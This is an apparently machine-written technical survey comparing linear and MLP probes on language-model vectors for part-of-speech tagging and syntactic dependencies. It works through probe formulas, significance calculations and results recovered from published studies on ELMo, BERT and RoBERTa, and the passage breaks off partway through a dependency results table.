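# How much MLP probes outperform linear probes on linguistic tasks

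## Linear and MLP probes, the four tasks, and what a gap can mean

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and computes a new version of that vector at each of its layers. The model is not explicitly trained to identify nouns or grammatical subjects. To find out whether its vectors still carry such information, researchers train a probe, a much smaller model that predicts a linguistic label from the vectors alone.

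A linear probe multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights and picks the label with the highest score. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or two hidden layers, each followed by a nonlinear step, between the vector and the scores. A large enough MLP can reproduce any linear probe exactly, so it usually scores at least as high on the same vectors. The gap is the MLP's accuracy minus the linear probe's. Some researchers take a large gap as a sign that the language model stores grammar in a nonlinear form, while others take it as a sign that the MLP learned the grammar during its own training.

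### How a probe is trained

The procedure starts from a corpus in which every word already has its correct label. The experimenter feeds each sentence through the language model and stores the vector that a chosen layer produces for each word. The model's weights are frozen, so only the probe's weights change from here on (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023, *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*). Because models often split a word into pieces, the experimenter also needs a rule for getting one vector per word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the vector of the last piece, while *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) averages the vectors of all the pieces.

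The stored vectors and their labels then serve as training data for the probe. A separate portion of the corpus, the development set, decides when training ends. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, halved the learning rate each time a pass over the data failed to bring a new low in the development-set error, and stopped after four such passes in a row. Accuracy should come from a third portion, the test set, which plays no part in training. (Hewitt and Liang report accuracy on the development set itself, which is slightly generous, since those sentences had steered the training.)

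The probe receives only a word's vector, not the sentence the word came from. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows why this restriction matters with the noun "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" but the direct object in "greed can blind love". A probe given just the vector for "love" can tell the two cases apart only if the language model has already encoded information about the surrounding words in that vector.

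### The probes as formulas

The vector of word i is hᵢ. The table gives weight counts for vectors of 1,024 numbers, 45 part-of-speech tags and hidden layers of 1,000 units, the sizes in Hewitt and Liang's default setup. The function g is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each probe ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to one.

| Probe | Scores | Weights |
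|---|---|---|
| Linear, one word | A hᵢ + b | 1,024 × 45 = 46,080 |
| MLP-1, one word | W₂ g(W₁ hᵢ) | 1,024,000 + 45,000 = 1,069,000 |
| MLP-2, one word | W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁ hᵢ)) | 1,024,000 + 1,000,000 + 45,000 = 2,069,000 |
| Bilinear, word pair | hⱼᵀ A hᵢ + b | 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 |
| MLP-1, word pair | W₂ g(W₁ [hⱼ; hᵢ]) | 2,048,000 + 1,000 = 2,049,000 |
| MLP-2, word pair | W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁ [hⱼ; hᵢ])) | 2,048,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 3,049,000 |

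The counts leave out the biases, the constants that a probe adds at each layer, which total about two thousand at most. In the first three rows, the probe outputs one score per tag. In the last three, it scores each candidate word j as a possible partner of word i, and the softmax runs over the words of the sentence. The notation [hⱼ; hᵢ] means the two vectors joined end to end.

Only the nonlinear function g separates an MLP probe from a linear one. Without g, the product of W₂ and W₁ would be a single matrix, and the MLP would be a linear probe. MLP probes usually have more weights than linear probes, but they don't have to. An MLP-1 with 10 hidden units has 10,690 weights, less than a quarter of the linear probe's, and Hewitt and Liang found that so small a hidden layer lowered part-of-speech tagging accuracy only slightly.

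The table compares the MLP with a weaker baseline for single words than for word pairs. For single words, MLP-1 has 23 times as many weights as the linear probe. For word pairs, it has about twice as many as the bilinear probe, which can already represent whether two words fit together by multiplying features of one by features of the other.

Some papers probe word pairs with a linear probe on a combination of the two vectors instead of a bilinear probe. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives a linear probe both vectors and their coordinate-by-coordinate product. This is equivalent to a bilinear probe with a diagonal matrix plus a separate linear term for each word. Ray Choudhury and Kalra give the linear probe the average of the two vectors. A linear probe on an average can only add up one score per word, and swapping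 the words leaves its answer unchanged, so an MLP has more room to improve on it. Papers that compare "linear" and "MLP" probes on word pairs can therefore be making quite different comparisons.

### The four tasks

The sentence "Mary pushed John" is enough to show all of them.

| Task | Input to the probe | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | One word | Mary: NNP (singular proper noun); pushed: VBD (past-tense verb); John: NNP |
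| Dependencies: finding the head | One word, with the other words as candidates | Mary: pushed; John: pushed |
| Dependencies: naming the relation | A word and its head | Mary: nominal subject; John: object |
| Semantic roles | A verb and one of its arguments | Mary: ARG0 (the pusher); John: ARG1 (the one pushed) |
| Named entities | A word or phrase | Mary: PERSON; John: PERSON |

A dependency analysis links each word to its head, the word it depends on, and labels the link. The main verb has no head inside the sentence, and Hewitt and Liang leave it out of the scoring. Semantic roles look much like dependencies in this example, but they describe meaning rather than grammar. In "John was pushed by Mary", John becomes the grammatical subject but keeps the role ARG1.

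The head-finding task has two versions, and accuracies on them are not comparable. Hewitt and Liang's probe picks the head from all the words in the sentence. Liu and colleagues' probe classifies whether the first word in a pair is the head of the second. Their data has one randomly chosen wrong head for every correct one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, put these tasks into one format, edge probing. The experimenter marks one or two spans of words, and the probe labels the span, or the relation between the two spans, from the vectors inside them. Their probe reduces each vector to 256 numbers, combines the vectors within a span into a weighted sum, and passes the result to a two-layer MLP that makes a yes-or-no decision for every possible label. They score it by F1, which combines precision and recall. The spans come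 from human annotation, so the probe doesn't have to identify "Mary" as a name, only classify what kind of name it is. This makes edge probing easier than full entity recognition or role labelling, so its scores are higher. Liu and colleagues use a harder setup for named entities, in which the probe labels every word in the text, including words that belong to no entity.

### Corpora and models

Three collections supply most of the labels. The Penn Treebank (1993) has 39,832 English training sentences with part-of-speech tags and phrase-structure trees. It doesn't label dependencies directly, so experimenters convert the trees, and different conversions give somewhat different links and relation names. OntoNotes 5.0 has named entities and semantic roles as well as tags and trees, on about 116,000 training sentences. Tenney and colleagues' version has 18 entity types and 66 role labels. Universal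 Dependencies applies one scheme of tags and relations to treebanks in more than a hundred languages. Its English Web Treebank has roughly 13,000 training sentences.

The older experiments probe ELMo and BERT, both from 2018. ELMo's bottom layer builds a vector for each word from its letters, without using the neighbouring words. Above it, two layers of recurrent networks process the sentence in both directions. BERT is a transformer, a network in which every word can draw on every other through attention, and it learned by filling in masked words. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained differently.

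Most newer models, including Llama and Qwen, are decoders. They learn to predict the next word, and each word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. In "Mary pushed John", a decoder's vector for "Mary" would be the same whatever came next, so a probe has no direct evidence there that Mary is a subject. Li and Subramani say that what is known about how language models encode linguistic information comes mainly from early models such as BERT and GPT-2. Their comparison covers 25 models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

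### Two ways to measure the gap

The plain measure is the difference in percentage points:

gap = MLP accuracy − linear accuracy

The alternative asks what share of the linear probe's errors the MLP removes:

share of errors removed = (MLP accuracy − linear accuracy) / (100 − linear accuracy)

Hewitt and Liang's default probes on ELMo's first layer show how much the gap in points and the share of errors removed can differ. On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe scored 97.2 and MLP-1 scored 97.3, a gap of 0.1 points that removes about 4% of the linear probe's errors. On finding each word's syntactic head, the bilinear probe scored 89.0 and MLP-1 scored 92.3, a gap of 3.3 points that removes 30% of the errors. The dependency gap is 33 times the tagging gap in points, but only about eight times as large in share of errors removed. The tagging comparison is also uncertain because both accuracies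 are rounded to one decimal. The true gap could be anywhere from nearly zero to 0.2 points, and the share of errors removed could be anywhere from nearly zero to 7%.

Gains in points and gains as a share of errors can rank tasks differently. Tenney and colleagues used the same MLP probe to compare two sets of vectors, ELMo's full vectors and its context-free bottom layer. Context raised part-of-speech F1 from 90.4 to 96.7 and semantic-role F1 from 74.1 to 90.1. The semantic-role gain was two and a half times as large in points, but context removed a slightly larger share of the errors in part of speech (66% against 62%). Points understate change on tasks where the baseline is already close to 100, and error shares magnify small and possibly accidental changes there, so a reader needs both.

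Li and Subramani instead define the gap as the MLP probe's selectivity minus the linear probe's. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the task minus the same probe's accuracy on a control task that can only be solved by memorization. When predicting a word's dictionary form, the MLP probe has higher accuracy but lower selectivity, so the gap is negative.

### What a gap can mean

Researchers disagreed about which probe to use well before anyone carefully measured the gap. The first probing studies, in 2015, used linear classifiers on word vectors that ignored context. Several groups kept using linear probes. The usual reason, given by Liu and colleagues, is that a weak probe shows what one can *easily* extract. By 2018 MLP probes were at least as common. Their advocates argued that a model might encode useful properties nonlinearly, and also that complex probes tended to show the same trends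 as simple ones.

One possible explanation for a gap is that the model encodes the information nonlinearly. Suppose two coordinates of a vector, x and y, each equal +1 or −1, and a word is a noun exactly when they differ. No weighted sum of x and y separates the nouns from the rest. An MLP with two hidden units can, because g(x − y) + g(y − x) equals 2 when the coordinates differ and 0 when they agree. Here the information is fully present in the vector but a linear probe misses it, so the gap reflects how the model stores it.

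On the other reading, the knowledge comes from the MLP itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a vector keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe could learn any task from enough labelled examples. In practice, the easiest way to do this is to rely on the word's identity. Tenney and colleagues' context-free baseline, which scores 90.4 for part of speech, shows how much a probe can get from that alone. A probe with a million weights can learn a separate answer for each common word, and some of its advantage over a linear probe may come from doing this better.

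Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice between these readings. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one knows the vector, H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows it, and H_q(T | R) is that remaining uncertainty as probe q estimates it. H_q(T | R) is never smaller than H(T | R), so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, whatever its size. On this account, a gap means only that the linear probe gave a looser bound. The account also holds that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, because BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences. A perfect probe would then teach us about English but not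 about BERT.

The argument is sound given its definition of information, but it shows that this kind of information is the wrong quantity for comparing models. Representations differ instead in how easily a simple learner can use them. Pimentel and colleagues concede this and say that nobody has rigorously defined ease. The gap is a crude measure of it. It measures how much adding hidden layers to a probe improves performance on particular vectors, which is worth knowing even when the source of the improvement is unclear.

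A linear probe may also score low because the vector lacks the information. Liu and colleagues tested for this on ELMo by replacing the linear probe with either an MLP or a small recurrent network of nearly the same size that could also read neighbouring vectors. In spotting grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.4, the MLP 47.5 and the recurrent probe 48.9, so the single vector held nearly all the information the recurrent probe could use. In naming the phrase three levels above a word in the syntax tree, the scores were 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0, so the MLP closed only part of the gap between the linear and recurrent probes, and the rest had to come from neighbouring words.

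Part of a gap can also come from how the experimenter trained the two probes. Li and Subramani compute the linear probe's weights with the ridge regression formula W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where X holds the vectors, Y holds the labels and λ penalizes large weights. An MLP has no such formula and needs step-by-step training. Their MLP also has only 64 hidden units, which is narrow for a task with very many possible labels. The difference between these two probes therefore mixes the effect of adding a hidden layer with the effects of that layer's narrow width and the fitting method.

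Settings matter even when the training method is the same. When Hewitt and Liang chose a separate weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each dependency probe to reduce memorization, the bilinear probe rose from 89.0 to 91.0 and MLP-1 fell from 92.3 to 90.5, so the gap went from 3.3 points to −0.5. They also report the default probes on the same ELMo layer a second time, at 89.7 and 92.5, a gap of 2.8. The two reports probably differ because they come from separate training runs. Ray Choudhury and Kalra come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained both probes for three passes over the data with the same optimizer, learning rate and dropout, and three runs of each probe differed by about 0.1%. Identical settings may still favor one probe, because a learning rate that suits 46,000 weights may not suit a million.

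## Part-of-speech tagging

An MLP probe can improve little on a linear probe at tagging, because the linear probe already labels about 97% of words correctly. On ELMo the MLP adds 0.1 percentage points. On BERT and RoBERTa it adds between 0.3 and 0.8 points in five of six comparisons and does worse than the linear probe in the sixth. These figures come from two studies, one by Hewitt and Liang and one by Ray Choudhury and Kalra, both of which also cover syntactic dependencies.

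### How the two studies worked

To find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang kept the language model fixed and varied the probe's size, dropout (the share of values randomly set to zero during training), weight decay, number of training sentences and number of training steps. They probed ELMo's first recurrent layer because Liu and colleagues had found that its vectors served the widest range of tasks. The default probes have no dropout or weight decay, so only the stopping rule discourages memorization.

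Ray Choudhury and Kalra instead kept the probes fixed and varied the data, because they suspected that many standard test sets contain items a probe can answer by recalling its training data. Their 17 datasets cover ten tasks, with three datasets for tagging, four for dependencies, two for named entities, one for semantic roles and seven for other tasks such as coreference and phrase structure. They trained each probe three times on each dataset and kept the best run. They also tried deeper MLPs and found little difference.

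| | Hewitt and Liang | Ray Choudhury and Kalra |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | ELMo, trained on 5.5 billion words | BERT-base (cased) and RoBERTa-base |
| Layer | First recurrent layer | Top layer |
| Numbers per vector | 1,024 | 768 |
| Vector for a word or phrase | ELMo's own vector for the word | Average over all word pieces |
| Tagging data | Penn Treebank | Penn Treebank, OntoNotes, English Web Treebank |
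| Scored on | Development set | Test set |
| MLP probe | One or two hidden layers of 1,000 units | One hidden layer of 1,024 units |
| Default dropout | None | 0.1 |
| Training | Up to about 40 passes, with early stopping | Three passes |

The MLPs are similar in size relative to their linear probes. With 45 tags, a linear probe on BERT-base vectors has 34,560 weights and the 1,024-unit MLP has 832,512, or 24 times as many, compared with 23 times for the default probes on ELMo. The training differs more. Three passes may be too few for one of the probes to reach its best accuracy, while 40 passes without dropout give a large MLP plenty of time to fit individual words.

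### The gap on ELMo

On ELMo, a linear probe scores 97.2, while MLP-1 and MLP-2 both score 97.3. The MLPs therefore lead by 0.1 points, and the second hidden layer gives no improvement at this precision.

Is 0.1 points more than chance? The development set has 40,117 tokens, so 0.1 points is about 40 of them. The standard error of a single accuracy p measured on n tokens is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.972 × 0.028 / 40,117) ≈ 0.0008,

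or 0.08 points. A 95% interval around the linear probe's score therefore runs from about 97.0 to 97.4, and the MLP's score falls inside it.

That calculation treats the probes separately, but both label the same tokens, so a more sensitive test looks only at tokens that exactly one probe gets right. If only the MLP is right on b tokens and only the linear probe is right on c, the gap is b − c tokens, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c). A gap of 40 tokens is significant at the usual 5% level only if b + c is below about 420. The linear probe makes about 1,120 errors, so the MLP would have to repeat at least four-fifths of them for b + c to stay below 420.

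Two probes on the same vectors might well share that many mistakes, but Hewitt and Liang don't report the overlap, so we can't complete the test. Rounding adds to the uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, but errors within one sentence often aren't.

Results also vary between training runs of the same probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra saw a spread of about 0.1 points, so a gap that small between the linear and MLP probes on ELMo could be noise if each was trained only once.

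Other settings give better evidence that the MLP has a real advantage:

| Setting | Linear | MLP-1 | MLP-2 | MLP-1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 0.1 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 0.4 |
| Very small probes | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 0.2 |

Dropout helps the MLP and slightly hurts the linear probe, which widens the gap to 0.4 points. Sampling noise would not explain a gap this large, since the standard error would be about 0.12 points even in the worst case, where the two probes never make the same mistake. If each probe uses the better of its first two settings, the gap is 0.3 points.

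The small probes give the cleanest comparison, although the paper describes them inconsistently. According to the caption of the results table, every tagging probe in this group has a bottleneck of ten numbers. The linear probe uses one matrix to reduce the vector to ten numbers and another to turn those into 45 scores, and the MLP adds a ReLU between the two. Both would then have 10,690 weights, and the 0.2-point gap would measure the effect of the nonlinearity alone. According to the running text, however, the MLPs have 45 hidden units, which would give them four and a half times as many weights as the linear probe. Under either description, a small MLP does as well as the full linear probe.

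### The gap on BERT and RoBERTa

Ray Choudhury and Kalra don't print accuracy on the full test sets. They print accuracy on a filtered test set, from which they removed the items that a probe could answer by recall, and the percentage by which accuracy fell:

drop = 100 × (full accuracy − filtered accuracy) / full accuracy

Full accuracy follows from rearranging this:

full accuracy = filtered accuracy / (1 − drop/100)

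For the linear probe on BERT and the Penn Treebank, the filtered accuracy is 83.33 and the drop is 13.88%, so the full accuracy is 83.33 / 0.8612 = 96.8. Both figures have to come from the same filter, Mem-Exact, because the paper also reports drops for two others. Under the formula, a negative drop means that accuracy rose after filtering. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite reading, but the formula is the safer guide. Both inputs have two decimals, so rounding can shift the gap between two recovered accuracies by at most 0.03 points.

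All the accuracies in this table are arithmetic from the printed figures:

| Test set | Model | Linear | MLP | Gap | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (56,684 tokens) | BERT | 96.8 | 97.1 | 0.3 | 10% |
| | RoBERTa | 97.0 | 97.4 | 0.4 | 12% |
| English Web Treebank (25,097 tokens) | BERT | 94.4 | 94.9 | 0.5 | 9% |
| | RoBERTa | 95.5 | 96.3 | 0.8 | 17% |
| OntoNotes (212,121 tokens) | BERT | 96.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 23% |
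| | RoBERTa | 97.9 | 97.5 | −0.4 | −20% |

The recovered numbers are plausible. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of BERT-base and reported the best layer's scores, 96.95 on the Penn Treebank and 95.21 on the English Web Treebank. The top-layer figures in the table are 0.2 and 0.8 points lower, and the top layer should do no better than the best one.

Sampling noise can't explain these gaps, since each of the six is more than twice its standard error, even assuming the two probes share no errors. The five positive gaps are also several times larger than the 0.1% spread between training runs.

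The negative gap is harder to explain. The linear probe on RoBERTa's OntoNotes vectors has the highest accuracy of the twelve in the table, and it looks out of line with the rest. On the Penn Treebank, RoBERTa beats BERT by 0.29 points with the linear probe and 0.32 with the MLP. On the English Web Treebank, the margins are 1.13 and 1.37, but on OntoNotes they are 1.35 and 0.12. A misprint in one of the two numbers behind the linear accuracy would produce this pattern, and so would an MLP that trained badly on RoBERTa's vectors. The paper doesn't discuss the negative gap, so it is safest to treat it as an anomaly. Excluding it raises the average gap from 0.4 to 0.6 points.

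The closest comparison with ELMo is on the Penn Treebank, where the gap is 0.3 or 0.4 points on BERT and RoBERTa and 0.1 on ELMo with default settings. The two studies differ in too many other ways to conclude from this that BERT stores part of speech in a less linear form. BERT's and RoBERTa's probes used dropout, while ELMo's default probes did not. With dropout, ELMo's gap is also 0.4 points, though this is only suggestive because the dropout rates differ (0.1 against 0.4). The layers differ too. ELMo's vectors come from its first recurrent layer and BERT's from its last layer, and the size of the gap on ELMo depends on the layer.

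### Which words the probes get wrong

A small gap can hide larger differences that cancel out. To look for them, Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes with default settings. For each type, they summed the confusion matrices, which count how often each correct tag receives each predicted tag, and then read through the errors by hand.

The MLP was slightly better on many tags, and its largest single improvement was in telling adjectives from nouns inside a phrase. For example, the Penn Treebank tags "rental" in "rental equipment" as an adjective (JJ). The MLP tagged it correctly, but the linear probe labelled it a noun (NN). The same happened with "Kan.-based" in "Kan.-based National Pizza". English freely uses nouns to modify other nouns, so adjectives and nouns are hard to tell apart in this position, and the paper calls the distinction quite subtle.

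The linear probe was substantially better than the MLP on singular proper nouns (NNP). The MLP often mislabelled them as plural proper nouns (NNPS) when they ended in -s, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co." and "Dataproducts". The treebank tags these words as singular because each belongs to the name of a single company.

Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP combines two separate cues, that the word looks plural and that it is a proper noun, and so reaches the wrong answer. They think the linear probe is less able to do this. If they are right, the MLP's extra power makes it a less faithful guide to what ELMo represents, because the probe itself combines the cues.

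The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because a linear probe can combine these cues too. Suppose one coordinate p is +1 for words that look plural and −1 for others, and another coordinate q is +1 for proper nouns and −1 for common nouns. A linear probe can score the four noun tags like this:

| Tag | Score |
|---|---|
| NN (singular common noun) | −p − q |
| NNS (plural common noun) | p − q |
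| NNP (singular proper noun) | −p + q |
| NNPS (plural proper noun) | p + q |

The tag that matches both cues always gets the highest score, so a plural-looking proper noun gets NNPS, the same mistake the MLP makes. The linear probe can't change the weight of the plural cue depending on other features of the word. An MLP can, and in training it may have learned to rely on a final -s more in some names than in others. The probes would then differ in how strongly they use the cue.

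Another possible explanation is that the MLP has learned how particular words are usually tagged. "Systems" and "operations" are usually plural, so an MLP that has learned this would tend to tag them as plural inside company names too. The MLP's accuracy on control tasks shows that it is far better than the linear probe at memorizing word forms. However, "Dataproducts" is a rare name that a probe would have had little chance to memorize, so the -s explanation fits it better. The paper includes no experiment that separates the two explanations. A simple test would be to compare the probes on names ending in -s that never occur in the training data.

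The MLP does better on some tags in the totals from ten probes, so its 0.1-point advantage is less likely to have come from one lucky run. But the two types of probe also make systematically different errors, and the 40-token difference is the MLP's gains on adjectives minus its losses on names. More disagreement between the probes increases the standard error, which weakens the case that the net gap is real.

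### What earlier comparisons measured

For tagging, the claim that complex probes show the same trends as simple ones goes back largely to two footnotes.

In *Investigating Language Universal and Specific Properties in Word Embeddings*, Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) probed static word vectors, which give each word form one vector regardless of context. They used three kinds of 64-dimensional vectors in up to 30 languages. The linear probe was a matrix fitted by least squares, and the other probe was an MLP with four hidden layers of 50, 80, 80 and 50 units. Since a static vector can't show which tag a word has in a particular sentence, the probes predicted the distribution of the word's tags across a whole treebank. A prediction counted as correct if its most probable tag was the word's most frequent one.

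According to a footnote, the nonlinear probe worked "significantly better" for all languages. The paper omits the linear results for lack of space, so the size of the gap is unknown. For English, the MLP scored 85.7% on the best of the three kinds of vectors, well below the scores on ELMo and BERT, so it had much more room to improve on a linear probe.

Qian and colleagues trained each probe on 90% of the words and tested it on the remaining 10%, so no test word occurred in training. This makes the experiment more informative than the later ones, because the MLP couldn't have gained its advantage by memorizing the tags of individual words. It must have found some pattern that carried over to new words, although a suffix or a cluster of similar words would be enough. The comparison is still loose, since the two probes differ in depth, size and fitting method.

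Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained translation systems, froze them and probed their vectors for part of speech in Arabic, German, French and Czech. Their main probe was an MLP with one hidden layer, usually of 500 units, and a dropout of 0.5. They reasoned that if the vectors are good, a nonlinear classifier should be able to extract useful information from them. In a footnote, they report that a linear probe gave "similar trends" but "overall lower results", without giving figures.

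Later papers repeated the point. *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) used an MLP and cited both footnotes. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) switched to a linear probe, reasoning that a stronger probe raises scores but doesn't typically change which vectors score higher. It cited Qian and colleagues and a chapter of Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis as support. That reasoning justifies using either probe to rank vectors, but it doesn't show how large the gap between the two probes is.

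A change of probe is more likely to reverse the ranking of two sets of vectors when their accuracies are close. In the translation study, replacing word-based vectors with character-based ones raised Arabic tagging accuracy from 80.3 to 93.7. No gap between probes in this section comes near 13 points, so a change of probe should not reverse that ranking. But in German, the word-based vectors from the encoder's first and second layers scored 93.6 and 93.5, and a change of probe could easily reverse their order.

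In the recovered accuracies, RoBERTa beats BERT on all three tagging sets with both probes, so the choice of probe doesn't change their ranking. It can change the size of RoBERTa's lead, which on OntoNotes is eleven times as large with the linear probe as with the MLP, although that result includes the suspicious accuracy.

Liu and colleagues measured tagging with linear probes only. They did compare linear and MLP probes on ELMo, but on four other tasks, two of which they chose because the linear probe was furthest behind the best specialized systems. Tagging was never a candidate on that criterion, as their linear scores make clear:

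| Vectors (best layer) | Penn Treebank | English Web Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (static vectors) | 90.49 | 83.93 |
| OpenAI transformer | 93.82 | 91.28 |
| BERT-large | 96.73 | 95.80 |
| BERT-base | 96.95 | 95.21 |
| ELMo | 97.26 | 95.61 |
| Best earlier system without pretraining | 97.96 | 95.82 |

On the Penn Treebank, the linear probe on ELMo scores 0.7 points below a system built specifically for tagging. An MLP probe sees only one frozen vector at a time, so a gain much larger than that would be surprising. On the English Web Treebank, the linear probe on BERT-large nearly matches the earlier record. An MLP on RoBERTa has a higher recovered accuracy, 96.3, so that record is not a strict upper limit.

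In the table, switching from GloVe to ELMo raises the linear probe's accuracy on the Penn Treebank by 6.8 points, while replacing the linear probe with an MLP on ELMo raises accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points. A linear probe learns most of what a probe can learn about tags from these vectors.

*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) similarly concluded that most of the relevant information is linear. Its MLP probes project each vector onto a small number of dimensions and then predict the linguistic label from those. The paper also replaced the MLP with a linear classifier to test whether the label was linear within the smaller space. The linear probes generally scored lower across the tasks, even with no limit on the number of dimensions, but the differences were not large.

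The OpenAI transformer is the model in the table most like today's decoders, because it also processes text only from left to right. Its linear probe has an error rate of 6.2% on the Penn Treebank, more than twice ELMo's 2.7%, so an MLP probe would have more errors to correct. Part of that gap is unrelated to reading direction, because the model was trained on lowercased text and capital letters help identify proper nouns.

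Recent work on larger models has focused more on how well simple probes predict part of speech than on the gap between linear and MLP probes. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained linear probes at nine depths, from layer 0 to layer 32, to identify nouns, verbs and adjectives. Further training of the language model generally raised the probes' accuracy in the later layers. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. Classifiers that used a compact set of those features had an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.88 at three depths. Their macro F1, which gives rare tags the same weight as common ones, rose from 0.77 to 0.81. The paper suggests that later layers may make the harder tags easier to separate linearly. If so, the gap on those tags should shrink with depth,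 and an MLP probe on the same vectors could test this. Li and Subramani ran both kinds of probe on recent models, but to predict dictionary forms and inflection, so their results don't measure the tagging gap for current decoders.

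## Syntactic dependencies

The gap between linear and MLP probes is about 3 to 21 points for dependencies, compared with less than one point for tagging. Its size depends heavily on how the simpler probe can combine two word vectors. Unlike tagging, which labels one word at a time, predicting a dependency requires determining whether two words belong together, and a probe that scores each word separately can't do that.

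### Why adding up scores fails

Suppose a linear probe receives a dependent i and a candidate head j as one long vector. It computes

score(i, j) = u · hᵢ + v · hⱼ + c

where u and v are the weights for the two halves and c is a constant. Whatever the weights, the result is one number for the dependent plus one number for the head. If the probe receives the average of the two vectors instead, u and v also have to be equal.

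In "Dogs chase cats while birds eat worms", "dogs" depends on "chase" and "birds" depends on "eat". The probe gives the dependent a score s and the head a score t, and it accepts the pair if s + t is positive.

| Pair | Correct answer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | Accept | s(dogs) + t(chase) + c |
| birds, eat | Accept | s(birds) + t(eat) + c |
| dogs, eat | Reject | s(dogs) + t(eat) + c |
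| birds, chase | Reject | s(birds) + t(chase) + c |

To get all four pairs right, the probe must give the two correct pairs positive totals and the two wrong pairs totals of zero or less. But the correct pairs' totals and the wrong pairs' totals have the same sum, s(dogs) + s(birds) + t(chase) + t(eat) + 2c, which can't be both positive and not positive. The probe therefore gets at least one pair wrong. This holds for any vectors, so a better language model wouldn't help.

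The additive probe does even worse when it has to choose a head from all the words in a sentence. For a given dependent, u · hᵢ + c is the same for every candidate head, so only v · hⱼ affects the choice, and the probe picks the same head for every dependent. In the example, "dogs", "cats" and "eat" depend on "chase", while "birds", "worms" and "while" depend on "eat", so the probe gets at most three of the six right.

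A bilinear probe avoids both failures because it multiplies features of one word by features of the other. Suppose one coordinate x is +1 for words in the main clause and −1 for words in the "while" clause. The product xᵢxⱼ is then +1 for both correct pairs and −1 for both wrong ones, so the preferred head changes with the dependent.

An MLP doesn't multiply its inputs, but two hidden units can detect whether two inputs have the same sign, as a product would. The sum g(xᵢ + xⱼ) + g(−xᵢ − xⱼ) equals 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. An MLP can do this even if it receives only the average of the two inputs, which is +1 or −1 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. So when an MLP beats an additive probe on word pairs, some of its lead comes from being able to compare two words, and that part of the lead isn't evidence that the language model stores syntax nonlinearly.

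### Choosing the head on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe as their simplest dependency probe, so their baseline doesn't have this handicap. They score each choice of head separately, so the chosen links don't have to form a tree. With MLP-2 added, the default results on ELMo's first recurrent layer are:

| Probe | Accuracy | Gap | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | | |
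| MLP-1 | 92.3 | 3.3 | 30% |
| MLP-2 | 93.9 | 4.9 | 45% |

The second hidden layer, which added nothing to tagging, adds 1.6 points here.

Noise can't explain gaps of this size. The development set has 38,417 words with a head, so a 3.3-point gap is about 1,270 words. Even if the bilinear probe and MLP-1 never made the same mistake, the standard error of their gap would be only about 0.2 points. Results probably vary more than that between training runs, but the 2.8-point gap in Hewitt and Liang's second report is also far from zero.

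Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about syntactic trees "is not available to a bilinear function". A preference for nearby heads shows how that could happen. Suppose the vectors stored a word's position in the sentence as a single number p. The nearest candidate is the one with the highest value of

−(pᵢ − pⱼ)² = 2pᵢpⱼ − pᵢ² − pⱼ²

A bilinear probe can compute 2pᵢpⱼ but not pⱼ². Its score is therefore linear in the candidate's position pⱼ, so the highest score always goes to a word at one end of the sentence. An MLP can approximate pⱼ². ELMo probably doesn't store position so simply, though, and Hewitt and Liang didn't test what the bilinear probe was missing. Their conclusion also depends on training settings, because MLP-1's lead disappears when each probe is trained with a suitable weight decay.

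### Judging and naming links on BERT and RoBERTa

Ray Choudhury and Kalra ran two dependency tasks. In the prediction task, the probe detects whether two words have a dependency link. In the naming task, it classifies the link between two words as one of about 40 relations. In both tasks, the probe's input is the average of the two words' vectors, so their linear probe is an additive probe with equal weights for both words.

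The accuracies below are calculated from their filtered scores and percentage drops, as for tagging. The last two columns use unrounded accuracies.

| Task and test set | Model | Linear | MLP | Gap | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, Penn Treebank (108,529 pairs) | BERT | 68.9 | 90.1 | 21.1 | 68% |
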